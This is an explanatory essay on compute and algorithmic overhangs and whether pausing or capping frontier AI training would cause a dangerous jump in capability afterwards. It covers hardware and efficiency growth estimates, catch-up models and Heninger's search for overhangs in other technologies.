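# Slowing or accelerating AI: compute and algorithmic overhangs

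## What an overhang is and how the argument against slowing AI runs

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is a stock of computer hardware or technical methods that the developers of the most advanced systems are not yet using but could quickly adopt. The idea matters mainly because of an argument against slowing AI down. The argument is that chips and methods would keep improving during a slowdown, so developers would come out of it with a large unused stock, and progress would then jump. Some people conclude that slowing AI would make it more dangerous, and a few conclude that going faster today is safer.

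A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, gains new abilities. A pause is a slowdown that stops those gains entirely. Whether either one leaves a dangerous overhang depends on a few quantities that people often confuse with one another.

### Compute, efficiency and takeoff

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train AI models and to run them, which engineers call inference. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, says that massive growth in compute has driven AI progress since 2020. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they use their compute. In their sample disclosure, 64% goes to capabilities research (work that makes models more capable), 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research,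 while 7% is idle. A rule against capabilities research would leave all of those chips in their data centres, where developers could use them for something else, or for capabilities research later.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. An improved network design, cleaner training data or a better training schedule raises efficiency without new chips, because the developer needs fewer arithmetic operations to reach the same result. If this year's methods need a third of the operations that last year's needed for the same test scores, efficiency has tripled.

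Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, and a year later it can afford four times as much hardware and its methods are three times as efficient. Its effective compute is then 4 × 3 = 12 times as large, so the new model is about as good as one that the old methods would have produced with 1.2 × 10^27 operations. After a second year at the same rates, effective compute would be 144 times its original level. Because the factors multiply, forecasters tend to count in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Growth of 12 times is about 1.1 orders of magnitude, and growth of 144 times is about 2.2.

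Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In current usage, a takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gave this debate much of its vocabulary, used longer timescales for slow takeoffs and shorter ones for fast takeoffs. According to the online reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, the book defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow in current usage but moderate in Bostrom's, so an older text that calls a slow takeoff unlikely may not be referring to one that short.

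### Three different overhangs

The oldest usage of the term concerns running AI systems. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why we need friendly AI*, imagine that computing power keeps doubling in line with Moore's law while the software for human-like general intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time someone writes it, cheap hardware is widespread. People could copy the first such AI across that hardware until AIs outnumber humans, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. For example, if a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, and the software arrives twenty years after the hardware for one copy became affordable, the same money runs about a thousand copies on the first day.

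AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term this way. It also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and stays rare for a while.

Some of this overhang exists even without a delay, because training a large model takes far more hardware than running it. One reader of AI Impacts' work estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI work) to train and about 8 to run. On those figures, the cluster that trained it could run 1,250 copies. The reader expected the mismatch to grow, since a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computing to train but only three times as much to run. AI Impacts agreed that people had used "overhang" to refer to how little computing it takes to run a trained model, but thought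 this usage had become less common.

A meaning to do with training had largely replaced the earlier one. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), an overhang exists to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission, above all by enlarging their training runs. It is measured in orders of magnitude of training compute, so a developer whose largest run used 10^26 operations, and which could launch a run of 10^28 within months, has an overhang of two.

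The difficult part of the claim is "within months." The same essay asks whether a laboratory that wanted a much larger run could carry it out soon, and whether the extra compute would make the model correspondingly stronger or mostly go to waste. One reason for doubt, according to Epoch AI, is that each further tenfold increase in scale lengthens the time between starting a project and having a product to sell. Investors could in theory pay for several orders of magnitude more compute, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars with uncertain returns, so Epoch AI expects them to increase their spending in steps. This overhang is therefore better measured by how much compute one developer could gather and use well at short notice than by the world's total supply of chips.

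The remaining kind of overhang is a stock of unused methods. Suppose a rule caps the size of training runs for three years while researchers keep publishing improvements that they test on small models. When the cap ends, developers can apply three years of improvements to large models at once. This stock is harder to measure than hardware because it includes methods that nobody has found yet but that would be easy to find. It may also be smaller than we would estimate from a simple trend line. AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements become available, or become the best choice, only at larger scale, which a cap would keep researchers from reaching.

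The term "compute overhang", or the older "hardware overhang", covers both spare hardware for running copies of an AI system and room for a larger training run. Unused methods are an algorithmic overhang. People who say just "overhang" may mean any of these, and they don't all grow or shrink together.

### From Bostrom's book to the debate about a pause

Bostrom used a simple equation to relate spare hardware to takeoff speed. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimization power applied to it (roughly, the quality and quantity of effort) divided by its recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). According to *Superintelligence 6*, he thought the recalcitrance of hardware could be low, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. A project that reaches human level with plenty of machines still to buy can therefore improve fast.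 Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

Some participants in the reading group were not convinced. One objected that if hardware is cheap and helpful, a project would surely buy a lot of it before reaching human level, and use every other such source of improvement too. Another suggested that the ability to exploit the resources might appear suddenly, but conceded that this sudden appearance would itself need explaining. In a deliberate slowdown, developers leave the hardware unused because someone has forbidden them to use it, which answers the objection more directly than anything in that exchange.

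The idea reached a much larger public in February 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman (2023) described four possible futures, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans) arrives soon or late and the takeoff after it is slow or fast. Altman reported that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, partly because shorter timelines seemed more likely to bring a "slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

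Altman did not define the term, and readers who discussed the statement on the forum LessWrong soon disagreed about what it meant. One thought the sentence was backwards, because developers still had room to increase their use of compute over the next few years. If AGI came very soon, they would be far from the limit and the overhang would be at its largest. Another thought Altman clearly meant that if work on AGI were delayed for ten years, hardware would improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

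Each of them was right about a different quantity. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the largest training run today uses a hundredth of the hardware a developer could quickly assemble, and that the amount of hardware a dollar buys doubles every two years. Running a copy of the finished AI, we also assume, always takes the same amount of computing.

| | AGI arrives now | AGI arrives in ten years, after steady scaling up to the limit | AGI arrives in ten years, just after a ten-year halt |
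|---|---|---|---|
| Room to enlarge the largest training run | 100-fold | none | 3,200-fold |
| Copies that a fixed budget can run, compared with today | 1 | 32 | 32 |

If AGI arrives early, fewer copies can run than after either ten years of steady work or a ten-year halt. Training runs have more room to grow than they would after the steady work, but much less than after the halt. The reader who had found Altman's sentence backwards agreed that the argument made sense on the other's reading, but called the terminology confusing and proposed distinguishing the two delays. "AGI in ten years" can mean that work continues for ten years, or that it stops for ten years and AGI is then built almost at once. Training runs fall far behind hardware only in the second case. Altman's sentence is about timelines in general, and it becomes an argument against slowing down only if the delay is something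 like a halt.

Nor did Altman's statement oppose every slowdown. As published by OpenAI, it also foresaw that the most advanced projects might have to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models, and that slowing down together at critical moments would probably be important. (His later plans to expand chip production, the subject of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, raise a separate question about motive.)

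The next month an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the overhang became a standard reply. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs translates directly into a larger compute overhang. It also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, so it makes sense to give up time now to gain time later.

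The argument has become urgent again in 2026 because the leading developers themselves are asking for ways to slow down. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, in *Built for broad benefit*. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Elon Musk backed Amodei's call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman also backed it, writing in a post that "we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development*).

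### The argument in six premises

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) is sceptical of the argument but presents the clearest version for testing. In its hypothetical, a worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more compute than before, and capabilities rise rapidly until they are back on their old trend. If we include improvements in methods as well as hardware, the argument has six steps.

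1. A slowdown stops developers from putting more compute and better methods into frontier models.
2. Hardware and methods keep improving in the meantime.
3. The slowdown ends.
4. Developers then take up the difference quickly.
5. Progress at that speed is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer time.
6. The extra danger outweighs the benefit of the delay.

At the growth rates in the earlier example, the effective compute available to developers grows 144-fold during a two-year pause while the frontier stands still. If developers then take six months to return to the old trend, they make up the two lost years of progress plus the usual six months' worth, which is five times the normal pace. If catching up takes two years, the pace is only double. In general, after a pause of length T and a catch-up period of length D, progress runs at 1 + T/D times its normal speed until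 the gap closes. A milder slowdown leaves a smaller gap. If a rule let the effective compute behind frontier models triple each year while the available amount grew twelvefold, the gap after two years would be 16-fold.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, so the sections below cover them separately. Some policies never create the stock. According to AI Impacts, the worry clearly does not apply to measures that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas. Hardware may also improve more slowly during a pause, because AI developers are among the main buyers of the relevant chips. An overhang is released only if someone reverses or evades the slowdown.

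The fourth premise depends on what a developer does once it is allowed to resume. *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simple models. In one, capabilities catch up with an underlying curve that kept rising during the pause. In the other, they resume from where they stopped and grow at the old rate. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two and does not claim to know where. The answer affects both the benefit and the danger of a pause. If capabilities catch up completely, they jump, and the world soon has the models it would have had without a pause. If they don't catch up at all, there is no jump, and every later model arrives late by the length of the pause.

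The argument that a sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress is that it leaves less time with each generation of models. Safety researchers have less time to work with systems near the frontier, and society has less time to get used to one level of capability before the next arrives. AI Impacts compares two years of gradual progress with two years of no progress followed by an instant jump of the same size. How much worse the jump is depends partly on how much powerful models help with safety research, because a pause delays that help.

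*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause is harmful on balance from the weaker claim that it is less helpful than a naive estimate suggests. The first five premises support only the weaker claim. The stronger claim also depends on the sixth premise, which requires some estimate of what people would do with the time a pause gives them. The case for accelerating AI depends on a further premise, that speeding up now would use up the spare hardware and methods faster than it adds to them.

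## List what the slowdown stops and what keeps growing

The first two premises of the argument are that a slowdown holds back frontier models and that hardware and methods keep improving in the meantime. Whether these premises are true depends on what the slowdown forbids, and proposals for "a pause" restrict quite different things. The table compares five of these proposals, assuming everyone complies until the slowdown ends.

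| Slowdown | What stops | What keeps growing | Unused stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Larger runs, and tests of new methods above the cap | Chips, smaller-scale research, training data | Hardware and methods |
| Ban on all capabilities research | Frontier training and experiments of every size | Chips for serving customers, records of how people use AI | Mostly hardware |
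| Limit on chip production | Most growth in the supply of compute | Methods, which developers can apply at once | Little, apart from chip designs and idle factories |
| Moratorium on new data centres | New buildings and power connections | Methods, chip designs, upgrades inside existing buildings | Chips in storage, if manufacturers keep making them |
| One company stopping alone | That company's frontier work | Everything, at its rivals | None for the world as a whole |

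Both premises hold fully only for the cap on training runs. Under a ban on capabilities research, hardware keeps improving but methods mostly don't.

Limits on chips and data centres restrict the supply of compute but leave developers free to use what they have. A developer can still move chips from serving customers to a record-breaking training run, so it has little reason to leave any idle. A data-centre moratorium could create a stock of unused chips if manufacturers kept making more than existing data centres could hold. Manufacturers would probably cut production before long, and owners would replace less efficient chips in existing buildings with some of the new ones. Other chips would go abroad if the moratorium covered a single country. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart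 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so an American moratorium would affect most of the market but leave other countries free to build data centres.

If one company stops alone, its rivals buy the chips and use the new methods, so the company loses its lead. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, at four months. A leading company that paused for that long would be selling something its customers could get for free. It might later catch up quickly by adopting what its rivals had published, but the frontier would not jump.

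### Hardware

Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

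These figures are for sales, but an overhang depends on the total stock of working chips. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li puts the stock's growth over the most recent year at 2.6-fold. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the stock would have grown at the same rate. The stock grew faster because sales used to grow faster, and its growth is now slowing towards 2.5-fold a year.

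Whether the growth would survive a slowdown depends on who buys the chips and why. Frontier developers are large buyers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These companies also use much of their compute for research. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither serving customers nor training runs, so experiments were probably the main use.

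But more than half of the world's AI compute is used by others, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, although OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry in 2025 and their share may rise. Suppose that frontier developers buy 40% of new chips, an invented figure, and use 64% of those for capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure. Capabilities research then accounts for about a quarter of chip sales. If a ban removed all of these orders overnight, nobody else bought the chips, and sales then resumed their 2.5-fold annual growth from the lower level, the world's stock of chips would be about 4.9 times its original size after two years, compared with 6.25 times without the ban.

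Even that estimate of the loss is probably too high, because other buyers would take some of the chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Companies that run models for customers could therefore use many of the chips that researchers gave up. A cap on training runs would also free fewer chips than a ban, since experiments below the cap would continue.

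The calculation leaves out expectations, which could matter more than current use. AI Impacts describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue and the promise of still better ones attracts investment. Cloud companies order chips and build data centres for customers they expect to have in several years. If models stopped improving, some of those customers would not come, and lenders might notice before the builders did. We can only guess at the size of this effect, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with a much lower growth rate.

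A slowdown that moved demand from research to serving customers might also change which overhang builds up. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as raw computing power. At those rates, the capacity to run copies of an AI system would grow 21-fold in two years, while the capacity for larger training runs would grow about sixfold.

### Algorithms

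We know much less about how fast methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is about threefold a year. It is based on how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls, after dividing out the falling cost of hardware, and it uses only open models to reduce the effect of changes in competition.

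Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It tries to account for post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant or a reasoning system, and which earlier estimates captured poorly. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is weak, because most estimates rest on a small number of models whose training compute outsiders have to guess.

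Other estimates fall well outside the usual range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure of 60-fold a year, but this is the fall in compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Developers can do that partly by distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without opening up higher ones, so it helps trailing companies more than it adds to an overhang at the frontier. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

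A cap on training runs would not stop most of the research behind these gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates how much compute the experiments in each innovation's original paper used. Half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap set at the compute OpenAI used in 2019 to train GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

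The experiments that used a significant amount of compute are growing by about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will use 10^24 operations in 2028, which is still 10 to 100 times less than frontier training runs used in 2025. A cap at the size of today's largest runs would therefore barely affect them. Barnett's estimates cover only published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. He also counts every innovation equally, regardless of how much compute it saved.

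This last point matters because a few innovations seem to account for most algorithmic progress. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with various modern improvements removed and measured how much more compute they needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

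Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared designs at different scales. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that switching to the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that dividing compute better between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7.

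In the paper's reconstruction, the total saving is 3,360-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, and those two changes account for 3.1 of the 3.5. This share is the paper's "88%". It is the closest published basis for the claim, common in debates about slowdowns, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

The figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to five orders of magnitude more compute. The paper also takes its estimates for data from other work and leaves out post-training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the paper may understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain, but other research suggests a 7-fold or 20-fold gain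 that grows with compute. Forethought also expects the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models to depend on scale, but admits that nobody has shown this conclusively.

Even if the 88% figure is right, a cap wouldn't necessarily stop 88% of algorithmic research, because developing a method can take far less compute than getting the full benefit from it. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. That is less than a ten-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs.

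The result does lower the amount of progress we should expect at a fixed scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever-larger Transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, and nothing when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Some of the recorded algorithmic progress therefore came from larger training runs making fuller use of an old idea, and that part stops under a compute cap. Forethought, working from an earlier version of the same results, calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 operations, compared with about every 7 months as compute actually rose. That is a 1.9-fold gain per year instead of 3.3-fold, and nearly all of the slower rate still comes from the Transformer.

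A cap would also keep developers from testing their ideas at full scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) found that the most valuable advances tended to depend on compute, and that such advances did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many other ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". After two years under a cap, developers would therefore have some promising methods that would fail in larger runs. They would also have missed some good methods, which they might find soon after the cap ended.

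AI Impacts doubts that preventing researchers from running larger models would shift their effort to algorithms and make methods improve faster than before. It argues that the people who scale up training runs can't easily switch to inventing new methods, and that a company that could have made faster algorithmic progress would already have been doing so.

A limit on chip production would have a broader effect, because it leaves less compute for experiments of every size. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. In their model, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute, so slower chip growth slows both algorithmic progress and the growth in task length. However, the model assumes there will be no software-driven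 intelligence explosion, the case in which algorithmic progress would depend least on chips.

### Data and engineering know-how

Better training data may explain as much of recent progress as better algorithms. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. It also observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that need scale.

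None of this work requires a frontier training run, so it could continue almost unaffected under a cap. Customers would also keep using existing models, which would produce more records of what those models get wrong. Data is therefore the input most likely to keep accumulating as it would have without the cap. Some of it might prove less useful in later, larger training runs. Forethought cites research in which filtering the data helped models trained with little compute but stopped helping at larger scale.

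A slowdown stops developers from gaining experience with very large training runs, because they get it only by doing them. AI Impacts gives the example of a run of 10^28 operations, which would go better if the same company had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. After a two-year cap, a company with six times the hardware it had before would have to either skip the intermediate sizes or take the time to go through them.

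Some engineering can still continue. Barnett's list includes ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips. Developing it took almost no operations in total, but required hardware equal to about 50 H100s for short tests. A cap on the operations in a training run would allow such work, but a tight limit on the hardware a laboratory may own would not. Under a long ban on all capabilities research, know-how would probably shrink as researchers moved to other fields.

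### A two-year cap in numbers

Suppose a cap holds frontier training runs at their present size for two years while compute grows 2.5-fold a year. At the end there is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as much compute as at the start, and the largest runs have used none of the increase. That is a compute overhang of 0.8 orders of magnitude. If investment weakens and compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, there is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as much compute, and the overhang is 0.35 orders of magnitude.

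The example uses the growth rate of chip sales as the growth rate of the stock. The error is small at 2.5-fold growth, because the two rates are now close, but large in the weaker case of 1.5-fold growth. After years of 2.5-fold growth, a year's sales at the current rate equal about nine-tenths of all the compute in use. If sales growth dropped to 1.5-fold now and no chips wore out, the stock would still be 3.8 times as large in two years. Sales would have to fall about a third below their current level and stay there for the stock to reach only 2.25 times its present size. The lower figure therefore describes a slump in the chip industry, so it is a good test of how much the argument depends on continued investment.

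The example also assumes that the largest run would take the same share of the world's compute after the cap as before it, but that share has been rising. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Two more years at that rate would have made the largest run 25 times as large.

Better algorithms multiply these figures. The next table compounds three of the yearly rates above over two years, which gives factors of 2.56, 9 and 100.

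| Growth of compute | Compute alone | With algorithms at 1.6-fold a year | At 3-fold | At 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 6.25 | 16 | 56 | 625 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.25 | 5.8 | 20 | 225 |

A sensible middle case is 56-fold, or about 1.75 orders of magnitude of effective compute, well below the 144-fold in the earlier invented example. The result depends far more on the algorithmic rate, which changes it by a factor of 39 along a row, than on whether investment is strong or weak, which changes it by a factor of less than 3 down a column.

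If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the buildup under a cap would be closer to 16, because the threefold estimates include gains that came from ever-larger runs. Reaching 625 would require improvements in data and post-training to continue at full speed with no larger models to try them on, which seems unlikely. An effective ban on all capabilities research would keep the algorithmic factor near 1 and leave the stock at roughly 6.25, or less if the loss of research orders reduced chip sales.

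## Estimate how much of the overhang turns into a jump

On the middle estimate, developers coming out of a two-year slowdown could draw on 56 times the effective compute behind today's frontier models. Progress would jump only if they could use that compute quickly, and there is little direct evidence on whether they could.

### Catching up, resuming, and the cases in between

The two models from AI Impacts, in which developers either catch up fully or resume at the old rate, give the upper and lower limits of the jump. On a graph of progress against time, both paths are flat for two years. The catch-up path then climbs steeply until it meets the line of uninterrupted progress, while the resume path runs parallel to that line, two years behind.

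If each year compute grows 2.5-fold and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. The table shows how far the frontier has moved beyond today's models, with each 7.5-fold gain equal to one year of progress.

| | Year 2, when limits end | Year 2.5 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Full catch-up within six months | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
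| Resume at the old rate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Research ban, hardware gap closes over a year | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Cap on run size, hardware gap closes over a year | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3 | 4 |

The last two rows are intermediate cases. Under a ban on all capabilities research, hardware grows 6.25-fold in two years, which is worth 0.9 years of progress, and methods don't improve. Developers recover those 0.9 years in the year after the ban ends, so progress that year runs at 1.9 times its normal speed, but they never recover the other 1.1 years.

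Under a cap on the size of training runs, developers can keep retraining models of the permitted size with better methods. If they can use the whole threefold yearly gain under the cap, the frontier moves at just over half its normal speed during the slowdown, and only the 6.25-fold hardware gap remains at the end. The 56-fold figure is therefore an upper bound for a cap, reached if developers release nothing new or the new methods only work in larger runs.

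If developers recover a fraction f of a pause of length T over a catch-up period D, progress during that period runs at 1 + fT/D times its normal speed, and a delay of (1 − f)T remains. For a research ban, f is roughly the share of normal progress that comes from hardware. That share is 66% when methods normally improve 1.6-fold a year, 45% at threefold, 28% at tenfold and 18% at 60-fold, the top of the range that *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes. When algorithmic progress is faster, a research ban therefore causes a longer delay, and developers recover a smaller share of the lost time in a jump.

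### What decides how fast developers catch up

The size of the jump depends heavily on how the limits end. Suppose that after the two-year cap, the ceiling on training runs rises fivefold each year instead of disappearing. Available compute is still growing 2.5-fold a year, so the ceiling takes about 2.6 years to catch up with it. Progress over that time is only about a third faster than normal, because effective compute grows 15-fold a year instead of the usual 7.5-fold.

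Even if the limits end all at once, a developer still has to pay for a much larger training run. Most of the extra chips would be busy serving customers, so the developer would have to outbid those customers or give up its own revenue. It is also uncertain how much capability the money would buy. AI Impacts puts it anywhere from full value to almost none.

A slowdown would also weaken the feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue and revenue attracts investment. A developer whose models did not improve for two years would attract fewer researchers and collect less useful data. AI Impacts therefore considers a full catch-up even less realistic. We think this argument is more convincing for a research ban than for a cap, since a capped developer could still improve its products and keep most of its staff.

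Setting up the hardware also takes time. A run 6.25 times as large would take 6.25 times as long on the old cluster, so a three-month run would last about 19 months. The developer would do better to assemble a larger cluster. If that takes three months, training takes four, and finishing and testing the model takes two (invented figures), outsiders see nothing new for nine months, and then one model closes most of the gap. Such lead times delay the jump without making it much smoother. A developer that knows the end date can also do part of the work in advance.

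Anything that developers have to learn at one scale before moving to the next could spread the jump out. For example, in 2020 researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. They had fitted it partly to small models, and Gundlach and colleagues show that it works well at the scales the researchers tested but wastes more and more compute above them. A corrected rule followed in 2022. A developer that went straight to a far larger run could make an expensive mistake of the same kind.

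How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, two years of growth is less than one tenfold step, which a developer might cross in a single run. Five years of growth is nearly a hundredfold, and a careful developer would want at least one large run at an intermediate scale.

Methods that accumulate during a slowdown may also help less than their published gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the improvements they tested and predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold saving. A developer who combined two years of published gains this way would make the same error. Barnett also raises the possibility that scarce compute would push researchers towards methods that suit small models. Such methods would help during a cap but add less to the jump after it.

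### Heninger's search for overhangs in other technologies

In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for the same pattern in the history of other technologies. Many technologies depend on one important input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel. He used a deliberately loose definition, in which an overhang occurs when something external, such as a war or a law, stops progress in a technology while its input keeps improving, and the better input then produces a burst of growth back towards the old trend. He excluded pauses caused by technical difficulties in the technology itself, because they are of little use for predicting what a policy would do.

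Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which track a product's cost and production over time, and from 21 case studies of possible sudden progress. When a graph showed steady growth, a pause and then rapid growth, he looked for the cause. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress didn't resume until 1963. The Second World War had moved industry to more urgent work, including developing jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the first Boeing 707s entered service. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of extremely rapid progress followed. The record did not quite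 return to its pre-war trend before stalling again. Heninger notes that even the most expensive record cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

Two other graphs showed the pattern expected from an overhang, but an overhang didn't cause it. Optical cable capacity grew, paused and then returned to its trend because moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required three technical changes at once. Particle accelerators went through similar bursts whenever physicists replaced a design that had reached its limits.

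The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933. American industry improved a great deal during Prohibition, and other countries kept producing alcohol, so cheaper ways to produce it should have been available when the ban ended. Heninger could not find production costs for the period, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

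He used nuclear power to show that people don't normally expect overhangs. The cost of building American reactors fell steadily in the 1960s and then rose as safety rules tightened. Nuclear advocates argue that looser rules could bring costs down about tenfold, to their 1960s level. If they believed in full catch-up, they would extend the old trend to the present and predict a millionfold reduction.

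Heninger answered "No" to the question in his title. He thought an AI overhang was plausible enough to worry about, but expected progress after a pause to resume at a similar or slower rate, if the pause ended at all. He suggested that bans rarely end completely, and that they drive away investors and talented people, with the talent slower to return. He also suggested that an input improves less when a major customer stops buying it.

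The study is good evidence against treating a jump as the default, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a pause ended suddenly, because there are few historical cases of that. Most of the study's hundreds of graphs contain no external pause followed by a complete release. Heninger reports many pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but doesn't say how many had external causes. Of the cases he describes in detail, only land speed and alcohol come close to testing the catch-up model. One shows a partial catch-up, and the other lacks the data needed to settle the question.

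### The objections and the naval treaty

Some readers thought the evidence was less one-sided than Heninger's "No". One would have preferred a summary saying that a single case barely matched. Another argued that nuclear power does have an overhang of better reactor designs that hardly anyone has built. On this view, if the rules were lifted, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then speed up. After a long ban on AI research, research teams could also need rebuilding.

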